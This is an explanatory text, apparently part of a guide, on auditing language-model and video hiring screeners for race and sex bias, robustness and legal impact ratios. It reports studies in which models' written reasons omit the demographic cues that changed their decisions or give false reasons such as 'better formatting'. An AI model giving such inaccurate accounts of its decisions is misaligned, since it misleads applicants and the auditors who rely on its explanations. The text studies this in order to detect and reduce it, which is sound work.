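| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

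(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male applicants. The later models favoured Black applicants and women or showed no clear difference. Most of the gaps are far too small to break the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted only about a quarter of applicants, is the exception. Its 5.8-point gender gap implies rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of roughly 0.79.

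A model can have a gap near zero and still be influenced by names. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), favouring the White applicant in 1,382 and the Black applicant in 1,421. Some of these differences may be random variation. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs, but they favoured Black applicants more consistently.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the direction of the bias. However, their sample includes only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex in 801 real teaching applications, GPT-3.5 rated women and racial minorities moderately higher than men and White applicants. The seven other models they tested generally did the same. The task may matter as much as the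 age of the model.

Results also differ on other tasks. The salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected from five older models favoured men. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate how well jobs suited applicants whose sex or race was stated explicitly in the prompt. Job adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White applicants. The adverts in the test for sex also differed in job title, so the wording may not explain the whole effect.

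Newer models are not consistently neutral either. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, showed gaps by both. Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, so its result may not hold for a screening model that reasons before answering.

### Whether the model picks the better applicant

A model can treat applicants the same regardless of name and still choose badly among them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés where the right answer was known. They had Claude and Gemini write résumés that exactly met the requirements of real job descriptions. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger version by adding one to three preferred ones. The model being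 tested could pick either résumé or abstain. In other pairs, the résumés had the same qualifications but differed in wording and in signs of race or sex, so the right answer was to abstain.

| Model | Correct pick, one qualification apart | Correct pick, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
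| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The ranges cover résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B seems no better than chance when one qualification separates the applicants, but 94% of its errors overall were abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B did more harm, since it picked the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors.

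When choosing between equally qualified applicants, the models selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The larger and newer models were generally better at picking the stronger applicant, but Claude Sonnet 4 still selected equally qualified applicants from different groups at different rates. The test is also easier than real screening because one résumé in each unequal pair has everything the other has and more, while real applicants usually have different strengths. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct picks was 9 percentage points lower on average.

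### Realistic company details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple substitution test but fail a more realistic one. They used 111 information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

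With a simple prompt, four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B) had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, differences in interview rates reached 12 points, or 15 with particular combinations of model, company and instruction.

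Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable gap in the Meta test. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the place of Claude 4 Sonnet there, because the latter rejected almost everyone.)

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's description included remarks about diversity, but removing them made little difference. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced a bias in the same direction.

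An ordinary relevance score for the company description would not reveal this problem, because it measures the description's effect on one applicant's result, and the description might lower both applicants' chances. The auditor needs to measure how the description changes the difference between them, which for Mistral was 11 − 2 = 9 points. The auditor should therefore test the employer's exact prompt and repeat the test whenever the employer changes the wording.

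### What the written reasons leave out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for mentions of race or sex in the tests where decisions were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained for longer reasoning, on 63 résumés where changing the demographic signals had changed the decision. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex either.

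One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the military and government. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude noted the background as a concern but called the core skills transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it rejected the applicant, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, and only the comparison reveals that Claude judged the same background differently. (The two names differ in both race and sex, so this pair cannot separate their effects.)

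Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that models don't mention:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less.
3. The screener judges both versions and writes its reasoning.
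4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning in those cases cites the feature.

Suppose changing the applicant's sex changes 80 of 1,336 hiring decisions, and 60 of those 80 favour the woman. The gap is (60 − 20)/1,336, or about 3 percentage points. If the stated reasons mention sex in no more than 30% of the 80 cases, the method classes the bias as unmentioned. The threshold allows for errors by the checking model, but some explanations may therefore mention a bias that the method classes as unmentioned.

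The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. In hiring, five of the seven had an unmentioned bias towards women and five towards applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. These effects were about 3 to 5 points. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't require it. In lending, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude's approval rate by 3.7 points, in favour of minority religions. Claude's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

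Grok mentioned demographics far more often. It mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But not every mention was an admission that it had used the feature. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the method could count as a mention. Grok also had racial biases in hiring that it didn't mention. Training models to reason didn't clearly make their explanations more complete. QwQ-32B and a related model without that training had the same number of unmentioned biases in lending.

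The method can miss a bias if nobody suggests the right feature, or if the reasons cite a proxy instead. When the researchers tested it by hiding biases in a model's instructions, it found 85% of them.

Written reasons can also be false. Castleman and colleagues found that models choosing between equally qualified applicants gave reasons such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. In the study by Keita and colleagues, the reasons described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency. This mostly reflected the stereotyped descriptions the researchers put in the résumés, so it is weak evidence that the model reacted to the applicant's sex. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

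An auditor should treat a written reason as a claim to test. If the model's stated reason for rejecting someone is a lack of cloud experience, the auditor can add that experience to the application and run the model again. A reason that cites a protected attribute deserves investigation, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Asking a second model to look for bias in the prediction is also unreliable, as the hate-speech tests of language-model judges showed.

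### Editing directions linked to race and sex

Since instructions did not reliably prevent bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the open models' activations directly. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on synthetic decision scenarios with known demographic groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the list to length 1. This gives a direction u that separates the groups.
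3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model reads a real application, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The researchers calculated one direction for race and one for sex, and subtracted both adjustments at every token and layer.

Suppose a layer has two numbers per token, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are (2, 3) for White applicants and (0.8, 1.4) for Black applicants. Their difference is (1.2, 1.6), which scaled to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the averages lie at 3.6 and 1.6, with a midpoint of 2.6. An activation of (4, 2) lies at 4.0 along u, so the edit moves it back by 1.4, to (3.16, 0.88). The edit moves every activation to 2.6 along u, so this direction no longer distinguishes applicants. Positions at right angles to u are unchanged.

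The edit typically reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a college instead of the applicant's name. The models had favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An edit calculated from other signals of race reduced that gap too, which suggests that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

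The edit's side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, but by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic test, the edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if two groups are equally large, raising one group's rate to match the other's increases the average by only half the gap. Even a 15-point gap would explain only 7.5 points of the 13.5-point increase, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well.

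The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using a closed model would have to ask the vendor to apply it. The experiments covered only Black and White applicants, and men and women.

### Reading activations for signs of bias

Measuring a model's activations could reveal a bias before it affects decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction that represents expertise in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They subtracted the average activation for statements by novices from the average for statements by experts, then measured how far each applicant's activation lay along that direction. In a hiring task, these measurements differed by race and sex, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly.

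Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 24.8%, so the direction can affect decisions. That doesn't prove that the much smaller differences between groups changed anyone's result, because they may be too small to change a yes-or-no answer, or other influences may cancel them. The label "expertise" is also doubtful for Llama, where readings were often higher for the applicants it rejected.

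Karvonen and Marks tried combining activation readings with relevance. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features that people can often interpret, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference between "yes" and "no". Models with more race- or sex-related features among the top contributors seemed to become more biased in realistic tests. When models reasoned before answering, features from later layers showed demographic information that was missing from the written reasons. But the researchers tested few models, could have analysed them in many ways, and could not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

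In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose a tool that would let a hiring manager inspect and edit such features in a résumé screener. They have not tested it.

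## Bias and sensitivity to small input changes

In the name-swap tests described in the last section, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to 12% of otherwise identical pairs, but it favoured each race about equally often. A model like this may have no preference between groups and may just be sensitive to small changes in its input, so that a new name has the same effect as a synonym or an extra comma. To distinguish this sensitivity from bias, an auditor needs separate definitions of bias and robustness.

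### Two definitions

Suppose a scorer accepts an application x when f(x) ≥ 0, and write h(x) for the decision to accept or reject. The decision is robust if

h(x + δ) = h(x) for every change δ of size at most ε.

The auditor chooses ε and decides how to measure size, for example as the number of words that change or the largest change in any pixel. A decision that isn't robust is fragile. The decision is free of direct bias if

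h(x) = h(x′), where x′ is the same application with the group signal swapped.

This second definition does not limit how much of the input can change. Replacing the face in a portrait changes thousands of pixels, but the decision should stay the same. The definition covers only the signal that the auditor swaps, not any proxies left on the application.

Neither property implies the other. Let q stand for an applicant's qualifications, and let g be 1 if the application signals a woman and 0 if it signals a man. One scorer uses f = q and the other uses f = q − 3g. The table shows four women, with changes in q of up to 0.5 counted as small:

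| Scorer | q | Score | Worst small change in q | g switched to 0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 2 | 2, accept | 1.5, accept | 2, accept | Robust, no direct bias |
| q | 0.1 | 0.1, accept | −0.4, reject | 0.1, accept | Fragile, no direct bias |
| q − 3g | 2 | −1, reject | −0.5, reject | 2, accept | Robust, direct bias |
| q − 3g | 2.8 | −0.2, reject | 0.3, accept | 2.8, accept | Fragile, direct bias |

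The decision about the woman in the third row would pass a robustness test because no small change in q gets her an interview, but she would get one if her application signalled a man. The woman in the second row would lose her interview after a shift of only −0.2, but so would a man with the same qualifications.

These labels describe single decisions, so an auditor has to test many applicants. With q = 5, the biased scorer gives a woman 2 and a man 5, and accepts both. The swap doesn't change the decision, but the 3-point penalty would matter if the employer interviewed only the highest scorers, so the auditor should compare scores as well as decisions. Robustness also varies between applicants, because a scorer with a cut-off is fragile for anyone whose score is next to it.

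Robustness to small input changes and freedom from bias are independent only if ε, the largest change the robustness test allows, is too small to alter the group signal. In text, even a one-word change may alter it. Changing "Emily" to "Ryan" replaces one word, as does changing "led" to "managed". A scorer whose decisions stayed the same after every one-word change would pass the name swap, but it would also have to treat "licensed" and "unlicensed" the same. A useful robustness test for text therefore needs a list of edits that should not matter, and whoever writes the list decides whether it includes name changes.

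### Why a gradient can miss a group effect

A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so it is better suited to finding fragility than direct bias. For example, a scorer's output might depend on the group signal g as f(g) = min(1, 2g). The output levels off once g reaches 0.5, so at g = 1 the slope is 0 and gradient times input gives the signal no relevance, even though changing g from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

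A slope can also suggest bias where there is none. If f(g) = 4g(1 − g), the slope at g = 1 is −4, which looks like a strong effect, but the output is 0 for both men and women. The slope describes how the output changes for values of g just below 1, and every actual application has g equal to 0 or 1.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of g = 0 give the correct differences, 1 and 0. An auditor who can switch g can get the same differences with less work by subtracting one output from the other.

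### Fragile decisions about résumés

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measures how sensitive hiring screens are to résumé presentation, without using any group signal. Chen and Xiao created 102 fictitious applicants for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant summaries, as paragraphs, in polished AI-style prose, and with errors typical of software text extraction. An automatic check rejected versions that changed the facts. Six small open language models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao used the scores to compare applicants in pairs.

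Changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B scored the stronger applicant higher in 78.1% of pairs, the highest rate of any model, but 29.6% of its outcomes changed. Mistral 7B scored the stronger applicant higher in 64.4% of pairs, and 41.4% of its outcomes changed. A tie counted as a separate outcome, so some of the changes were from a tie to a narrow win rather than from one winner to the other.

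This experiment does not show discrimination. But applicants differ in the templates and writing help available to them, and if those differences correlate with group membership, a model that is sensitive to small input changes can select groups at different rates without responding to sex or race.

Sensitivity to small input changes can also produce false evidence of bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined audits that force a language model to choose between two résumés. Across 41,717 comparisons, these audits produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups, far below four-fifths. The paper attributes this result to format and position effects, not genuine bias. An auditor can guard against position effects by showing each pair in both orders, or avoid them by scoring each résumé separately, as Chen and Xiao did.

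Auditors can use neutral edits as a baseline for name swaps. Suppose replacing a white-sounding name with a Black-sounding one changes 12% of decisions, and replacing one white-sounding name with another changes 11%. Most of the changes from the first swap could then come from the model's general sensitivity to small edits. The auditor should still check which name the changed decisions favor. If three-quarters of the decisions changed by the first swap favor the white-sounding name, the model is racially biased as well as sensitive to small edits.

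### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition of fairness that looks very like robustness. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

Here M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1. When the only outcomes are "interview" and "reject", D can be the difference between the two people's chances of an interview. If d is 0.05 for two applicants, those chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

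A fixed cut-off breaks the rule that similar applicants should be treated similarly, because an applicant just above it always gets an interview while a very similar applicant just below it never does. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow the system to choose partly at random, so that the chance of an interview can rise gradually with an applicant's score.

Whether the rule prevents fragility or bias depends on d:

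- If d counts the share of words that differ, the rule limits fragility. It also treats a licensed and an unlicensed nurse as almost identical.
- If d is 0 for two applications that differ only in the name, the rule forbids direct bias through names.
- If d comes from past ratings that undervalued women, the rule may allow the system to keep undervaluing them.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the similarity measure d is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees similar selection rates for two groups only if the groups are close under d, meaning that members of one could be matched to members of the other with small average differences.

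Later work has looked for practical substitutes. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) has a panel of experts judge the similarity of a small sample of pairs, and notes that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) suggests measuring similarity between policyholders by their expected losses. It assesses individual fairness by how sharply a premium changes when a customer's features change slightly, which is close to a robustness test. If such a test varied only q, it would give the same result for the scorers q and q − 3g in the example above, because both scores change by one point for each point of q.

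The same difficulty arises when a system's output is text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ in a sensitive attribute, and reports a "fairness bug" if the similarity in meaning between the answers falls below a threshold. The researchers chose the similarity measure that most consistently found bugs at a threshold of 0.9. But a measure that finds more bugs may also pick up harmless variation in wording, so auditors should compare two answers to the same prompt as well.

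### Training a model to ignore identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* treats a change of identity word as one of the input changes that a model should withstand. A model is fair under its definition if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x),

where Φ(x) contains the versions of a text with other identity words. A robustness test would use the same formula, but Φ(x) would contain all small changes to the text. (The ε here limits the change in the output, not the input.)

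The researchers started with a model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They tried three remedies. "Blindness" replaced every listed identity word with the same token. Augmentation added copies of the training comments with the words swapped. Logit pairing, which they borrowed from robustness research, added a penalty to the training loss:

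λ × the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|,

where s is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Model | Toxicity of the "gay" sentence | Toxicity of the "straight" sentence | Average gap, 35 words used in training | Average gap, 12 other identity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 2% | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 61% | 61% | 0.000 | 0.090 |
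| Augmentation | 82% | 11% | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 14% | 14% | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blindness removed the difference between the two sentences by making the model rate both as probably toxic, while logit pairing made it rate both as harmless. Neither method helped much with identity words left out of training, so the models had learned to treat particular words alike but were still sensitive to others. Similarly, a hiring model that scores applicants the same when familiar names are swapped could still be sensitive to names its developer never used.

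Treating identity words equally is also sometimes wrong. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" usually isn't. Logit pairing made the model miss 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and for 27 of these, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word should have changed the model's answer. Similarly, if a job requires membership of a particular religious body, a screening model shouldn't ignore that membership.

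*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) extends the approach to models that write open-ended answers. Two good answers may use different words, so the paper requires similar behaviour on the task instead of identical text. According to the paper, standard reward models and reinforcement learning don't enforce this, and it proposes training objectives that do.

An auditor also has to decide what else should change with the group signal. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) builds two kinds of test pairs from tables of personal data. The first switches only the sensitive feature, which tests for direct bias. In the second, a language model also changes any features it predicts the switch would affect. This tests for more than direct bias, and the result depends on the language model's assumptions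 about men and women.

### Groups that sit closer to the cut-off

A scorer can ignore the group signal and still make more fragile decisions about one group. Suppose the scorer q evaluates 100 men and 100 women:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| −1 | 50 | 50 |

The scorer accepts half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. If errors from a new document reader then lower every applicant's score by 0.2 points, the scorer accepts 40 men and 10 women, and the ratio falls to 0.25. Swapping g would have no effect either before or after the new reader is introduced.

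In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias. They compare the share of each group that is farther than a distance τ from the model's decision boundary, counting only correct predictions. If all the decisions in the table are correct and τ = 0.5, the shares are 90% for men and 60% for women.

In a neural network, the exact distance to the decision boundary is too hard to calculate, so the researchers estimated it in two ways. An attack searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction, and the boundary can be no farther away than the size of any change it finds. Randomised smoothing averages the model's output over many noisy copies of the input and gives a distance within which the averaged prediction very probably stays the same. The researchers compared both estimates with exact distances in a simple model, across 151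 groups of images. The attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 83% of cases, and smoothing did so in 67%.

They then tested networks that predicted people's age group from photographs in UTKFace, a public dataset. By the smoothing measure, faces labelled "black" tended to be less robust than the others in every fully trained network, and faces labelled "asian" tended to be more robust. For some age groups, the direction varied between networks. The differences therefore seem to come partly from the data and partly from the model. A blurry webcam could harm one group of applicants more than another, even if the model was equally accurate for both on clear pictures.

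### Whether robust training widens the gap

Developers can make a model more robust with adversarial training. For each training example, an algorithm looks for the small change that would do most to make the model wrong, and the model learns from the altered example. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that this helps some groups of images much more than others. Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset with equal numbers of pictures in ten classes:

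| Class | Error on clean images: ordinary → robust training | Error on attacked images: ordinary → robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Cats were already harder to recognise, and robust training reduced the model's accuracy on them more and gave them less protection. Xu and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a simple case with two classes, one more varied than the other. Robust training moves the decision boundary towards the more varied class, so the model misclassifies more of that class and fewer of the other.

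The groups in this study are the classes that the model predicts. In hiring, the equivalent groups would be suitable and unsuitable applicants, not men and women. The result suggests that robust training might make a screener reject more of the suitable applicants, if they are the more varied class, but it doesn't show that the training would harm women more than men. Most later work uses "group" in the same way. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several methods that adjust the training for each class, and *GF-Score* (2026) measures how robustness differs between a trained model's classes without attacking the model.

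Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested robust training with men and women as the groups. Their models used US census data, excluding sex, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The attacks altered only numerical features, such as age and working hours. A third version of the training also limited the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The gap in the table is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the share of women, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

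| Model | Training | Gap, clean data | Gap, attacked data | Balanced accuracy, attacked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | Robust | 18.48 | 19.18 | 71.88% |
| Logistic regression | Robust, with limit | 9.13 | 9.17 | 67.30% |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 | 62.75% |
| Neural network | Robust | 18.30 | 18.89 | 74.20% |
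| Neural network | Robust, with limit | 10.04 | 9.59 | 71.09% |

The attacks widened the gap in the ordinary models, although they were designed only to cause errors. Robust training prevented most of that increase but left the original gap almost unchanged, and only the explicit limit narrowed it.

On clean data, robust training increased men's advantage in being correctly identified as high earners from 12.2 to 17.3 points with logistic regression, and from 8.0 to 8.7 points with the neural network. When the researchers added the limit and tested the models under attack, women had the advantage instead, by 2.7 points with logistic regression and 9.8 with the neural network. These figures are averages over three runs and varied by four to five points between runs, so the reversal is fairly clear only for the neural network. An employer that buys a screener sold as robust should still ask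 for its selection rates and error rates by group.

### The Bavarian Broadcasting experiment

In 2021, journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a public broadcaster in Germany, tested a video-interview tool made by Retorio, a start-up in Munich. The tool rated applicants on five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's own account of its methods, explains that the team made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and video producers edited recordings of a diverse group of other people. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports these results:

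| Change | Effect on scores | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf or art behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic | Fragility |
| Glasses on the actress | Less conscientious | Fragility, or bias by age or disability |
| Headscarf on the actress | Much less neurotic | Bias by religion, or a reaction to any head covering |
| Darker video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic | Fragility, bias by skin colour, or both |

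Reacting to the bookshelf in the background is the clearest case of fragility, since a bookshelf has almost nothing to do with how someone would do the job. But a bookshelf can fill much of the background and change many pixels, so a tool could be robust to every faint disturbance of the picture and still react to it. To test for this kind of fragility, testers have to specify which changes shouldn't matter, such as a different wall, just as they specify the group signals when testing for bias.

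A headscarf can signal the wearer's religion, so the lower neuroticism score is evidence of bias, even though it would probably help an applicant. The headscarf could have the opposite effect on another person's score or on another trait. To check whether the tool was reacting to religion or just to covered hair, an auditor could film the actress in a woollen hat of the same colour. If the hat had the same effect, the tool might not distinguish it from a headscarf, but scores would still change for women who wear headscarves for religious reasons.

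The effect of glasses is harder to interpret. They could interfere with the tool's analysis of the eyes, or the tool could have learned to associate glasses with a certain kind of person. Older people are more likely to need them, so even a purely technical fault could affect age groups differently.

Darkening a video changes both the lighting and the apparent skin colour. An auditor could separate these by darkening only the background, then only the face, and by making the same edits to videos of white people. If the scores of Black and white applicants fell equally, the tool would be fragile to lighting. If those of Black applicants fell further, the fragility would also be unequal:

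difference = (change in score for Black applicants) − (change in score for white applicants).

For example, if darkening raised neuroticism scores by 12 points for Black applicants and 5 for white applicants, both groups would share a 5-point effect, and Black applicants would have an extra 7-point effect. The same calculation works for bookshelves and glasses. Like a name test, it requires many examples from each group.

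Retorio's tool was supposed to analyse the voice as well, but changes to the sound had little effect. Retorio replied that factors such as appearance also count in a normal job interview. This doesn't explain why a bookshelf would be evidence of conscientiousness. The experiment measured personality scores, so it doesn't show how many applicants would have lost an interview.

Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, cite the experiment in a broader criticism of hiring tools. They argue that vendors who promise to remove race and gender mistake them for separable attributes of a person, when race and gender are systems of power that shape how people see one another. Their argument also applies to the variable g in the scorers above, where sex can change without affecting anything else. The actress with the headscarf was white, and the tool might have responded differently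 to the same scarf on a Black or South Asian woman. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with women of several ethnic backgrounds and report each group's result separately.

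## What relevance scores show about fairness, and what the law asks

A model can rely on sex and still select men and women at the same rate, or ignore sex and select them at different rates. Relevance scores and impact ratios can therefore lead an auditor to opposite conclusions about the same model, and the law has different rules for reliance on sex and for unequal selection rates.

### Reliance and unequal outcomes

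Suppose a screener interviews everyone who passes a test, and 60% of men and 40% of women pass. Switching the sex field on an application doesn't change the result, so sex gets zero relevance (unless the auditor uses conditional Shapley values, which share credit between correlated features). But the impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

Suppose an employer uses a graded test that underrates women by one point. A hundred men and a hundred equally able women apply. The men are spread evenly over scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the women over 4, 5, 6 and 7. With a cut-off of 7, the employer interviews 50 men and 25 women. If the model adds a point to each woman's score, the employer interviews 50 of each.

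| Model | Effect of switching the sex field | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail test | None | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Graded test | None | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Graded test plus a point for women | 1 point | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

An auditor looking for relevance on sex would flag only the model that selects men and women at equal rates, while one looking at impact ratios would flag only the other two. Neither auditor could tell whether the graded test underrates women. To find out, the employer would have to compare test scores with later job performance. If the test scores women one point too low, women who scored 6 should do the job about as well as men who scored 7.

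The extra point may also be illegal. Since 1991, US civil rights law has barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex, so a US employer would have to fix or replace the test instead.

Relevance scores can still help explain a low impact ratio. In the pass-or-fail example, all the relevance falls on the test, and the auditor can combine this with the pass rates, as with "netball" earlier. Everyone who passes gets an interview and no one else does, so the test accounts for the whole gap in interview rates because the pass rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. The auditor then knows that the employer has to justify the test.

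### Averages and cut-offs

Positive and negative relevance scores can also cancel when averaged across jobs. Suppose a model takes 4 points from women who apply for warehouse jobs and gives 4 extra points to women who apply for reception jobs. If equal numbers of women apply for each, the average relevance of being a woman is zero. The impact ratio for the two jobs combined may also look acceptable. Calculating both figures for each job would reveal the problem.

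Large relevance scores can also distract from the decisions that matter. In the next example, a model starts each applicant at 40 points, adds points for qualifications and deducts points from women. The cut-off for an interview is 60.

| Applicant | Qualifications | Sex | Score | Score without the deduction | Share of relevance on sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +10 | −20 | 30, reject | 50, reject | 67% |
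| Beth | +21 | −2 | 59, reject | 61, interview | 9% |

Sex accounts for two-thirds of the relevance in Anna's case, but she would have missed the interview even without the deduction. Beth missed hers because of a 2-point deduction. If the employer lowered the cut-off to 45, the deduction would keep Anna from getting an interview but would not change Beth's result. An auditor therefore needs to know the cut-off as well as the relevance scores.

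### Finding the decisions that changed

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, measured how well the protected share of relevance identifies decisions like Beth's. Barach trained a simple model on US census data and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. The inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. To audit a decision, Barach reset all three of these fields to the values of a privileged group and scored the person again:

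Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with the protected fields reset).

A decision counted as changed if the two scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. Barach then compared several ways of identifying the changed decisions. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Protected fields' share of total relevance | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
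| Size of the shift, ignoring its sign | 0.963 |

Sorting decisions by the protected share of relevance worked much worse than sorting them at random. Barach says this is because the share can be high for people far below the cut-off, like Anna, and low for people just under it, like Beth.

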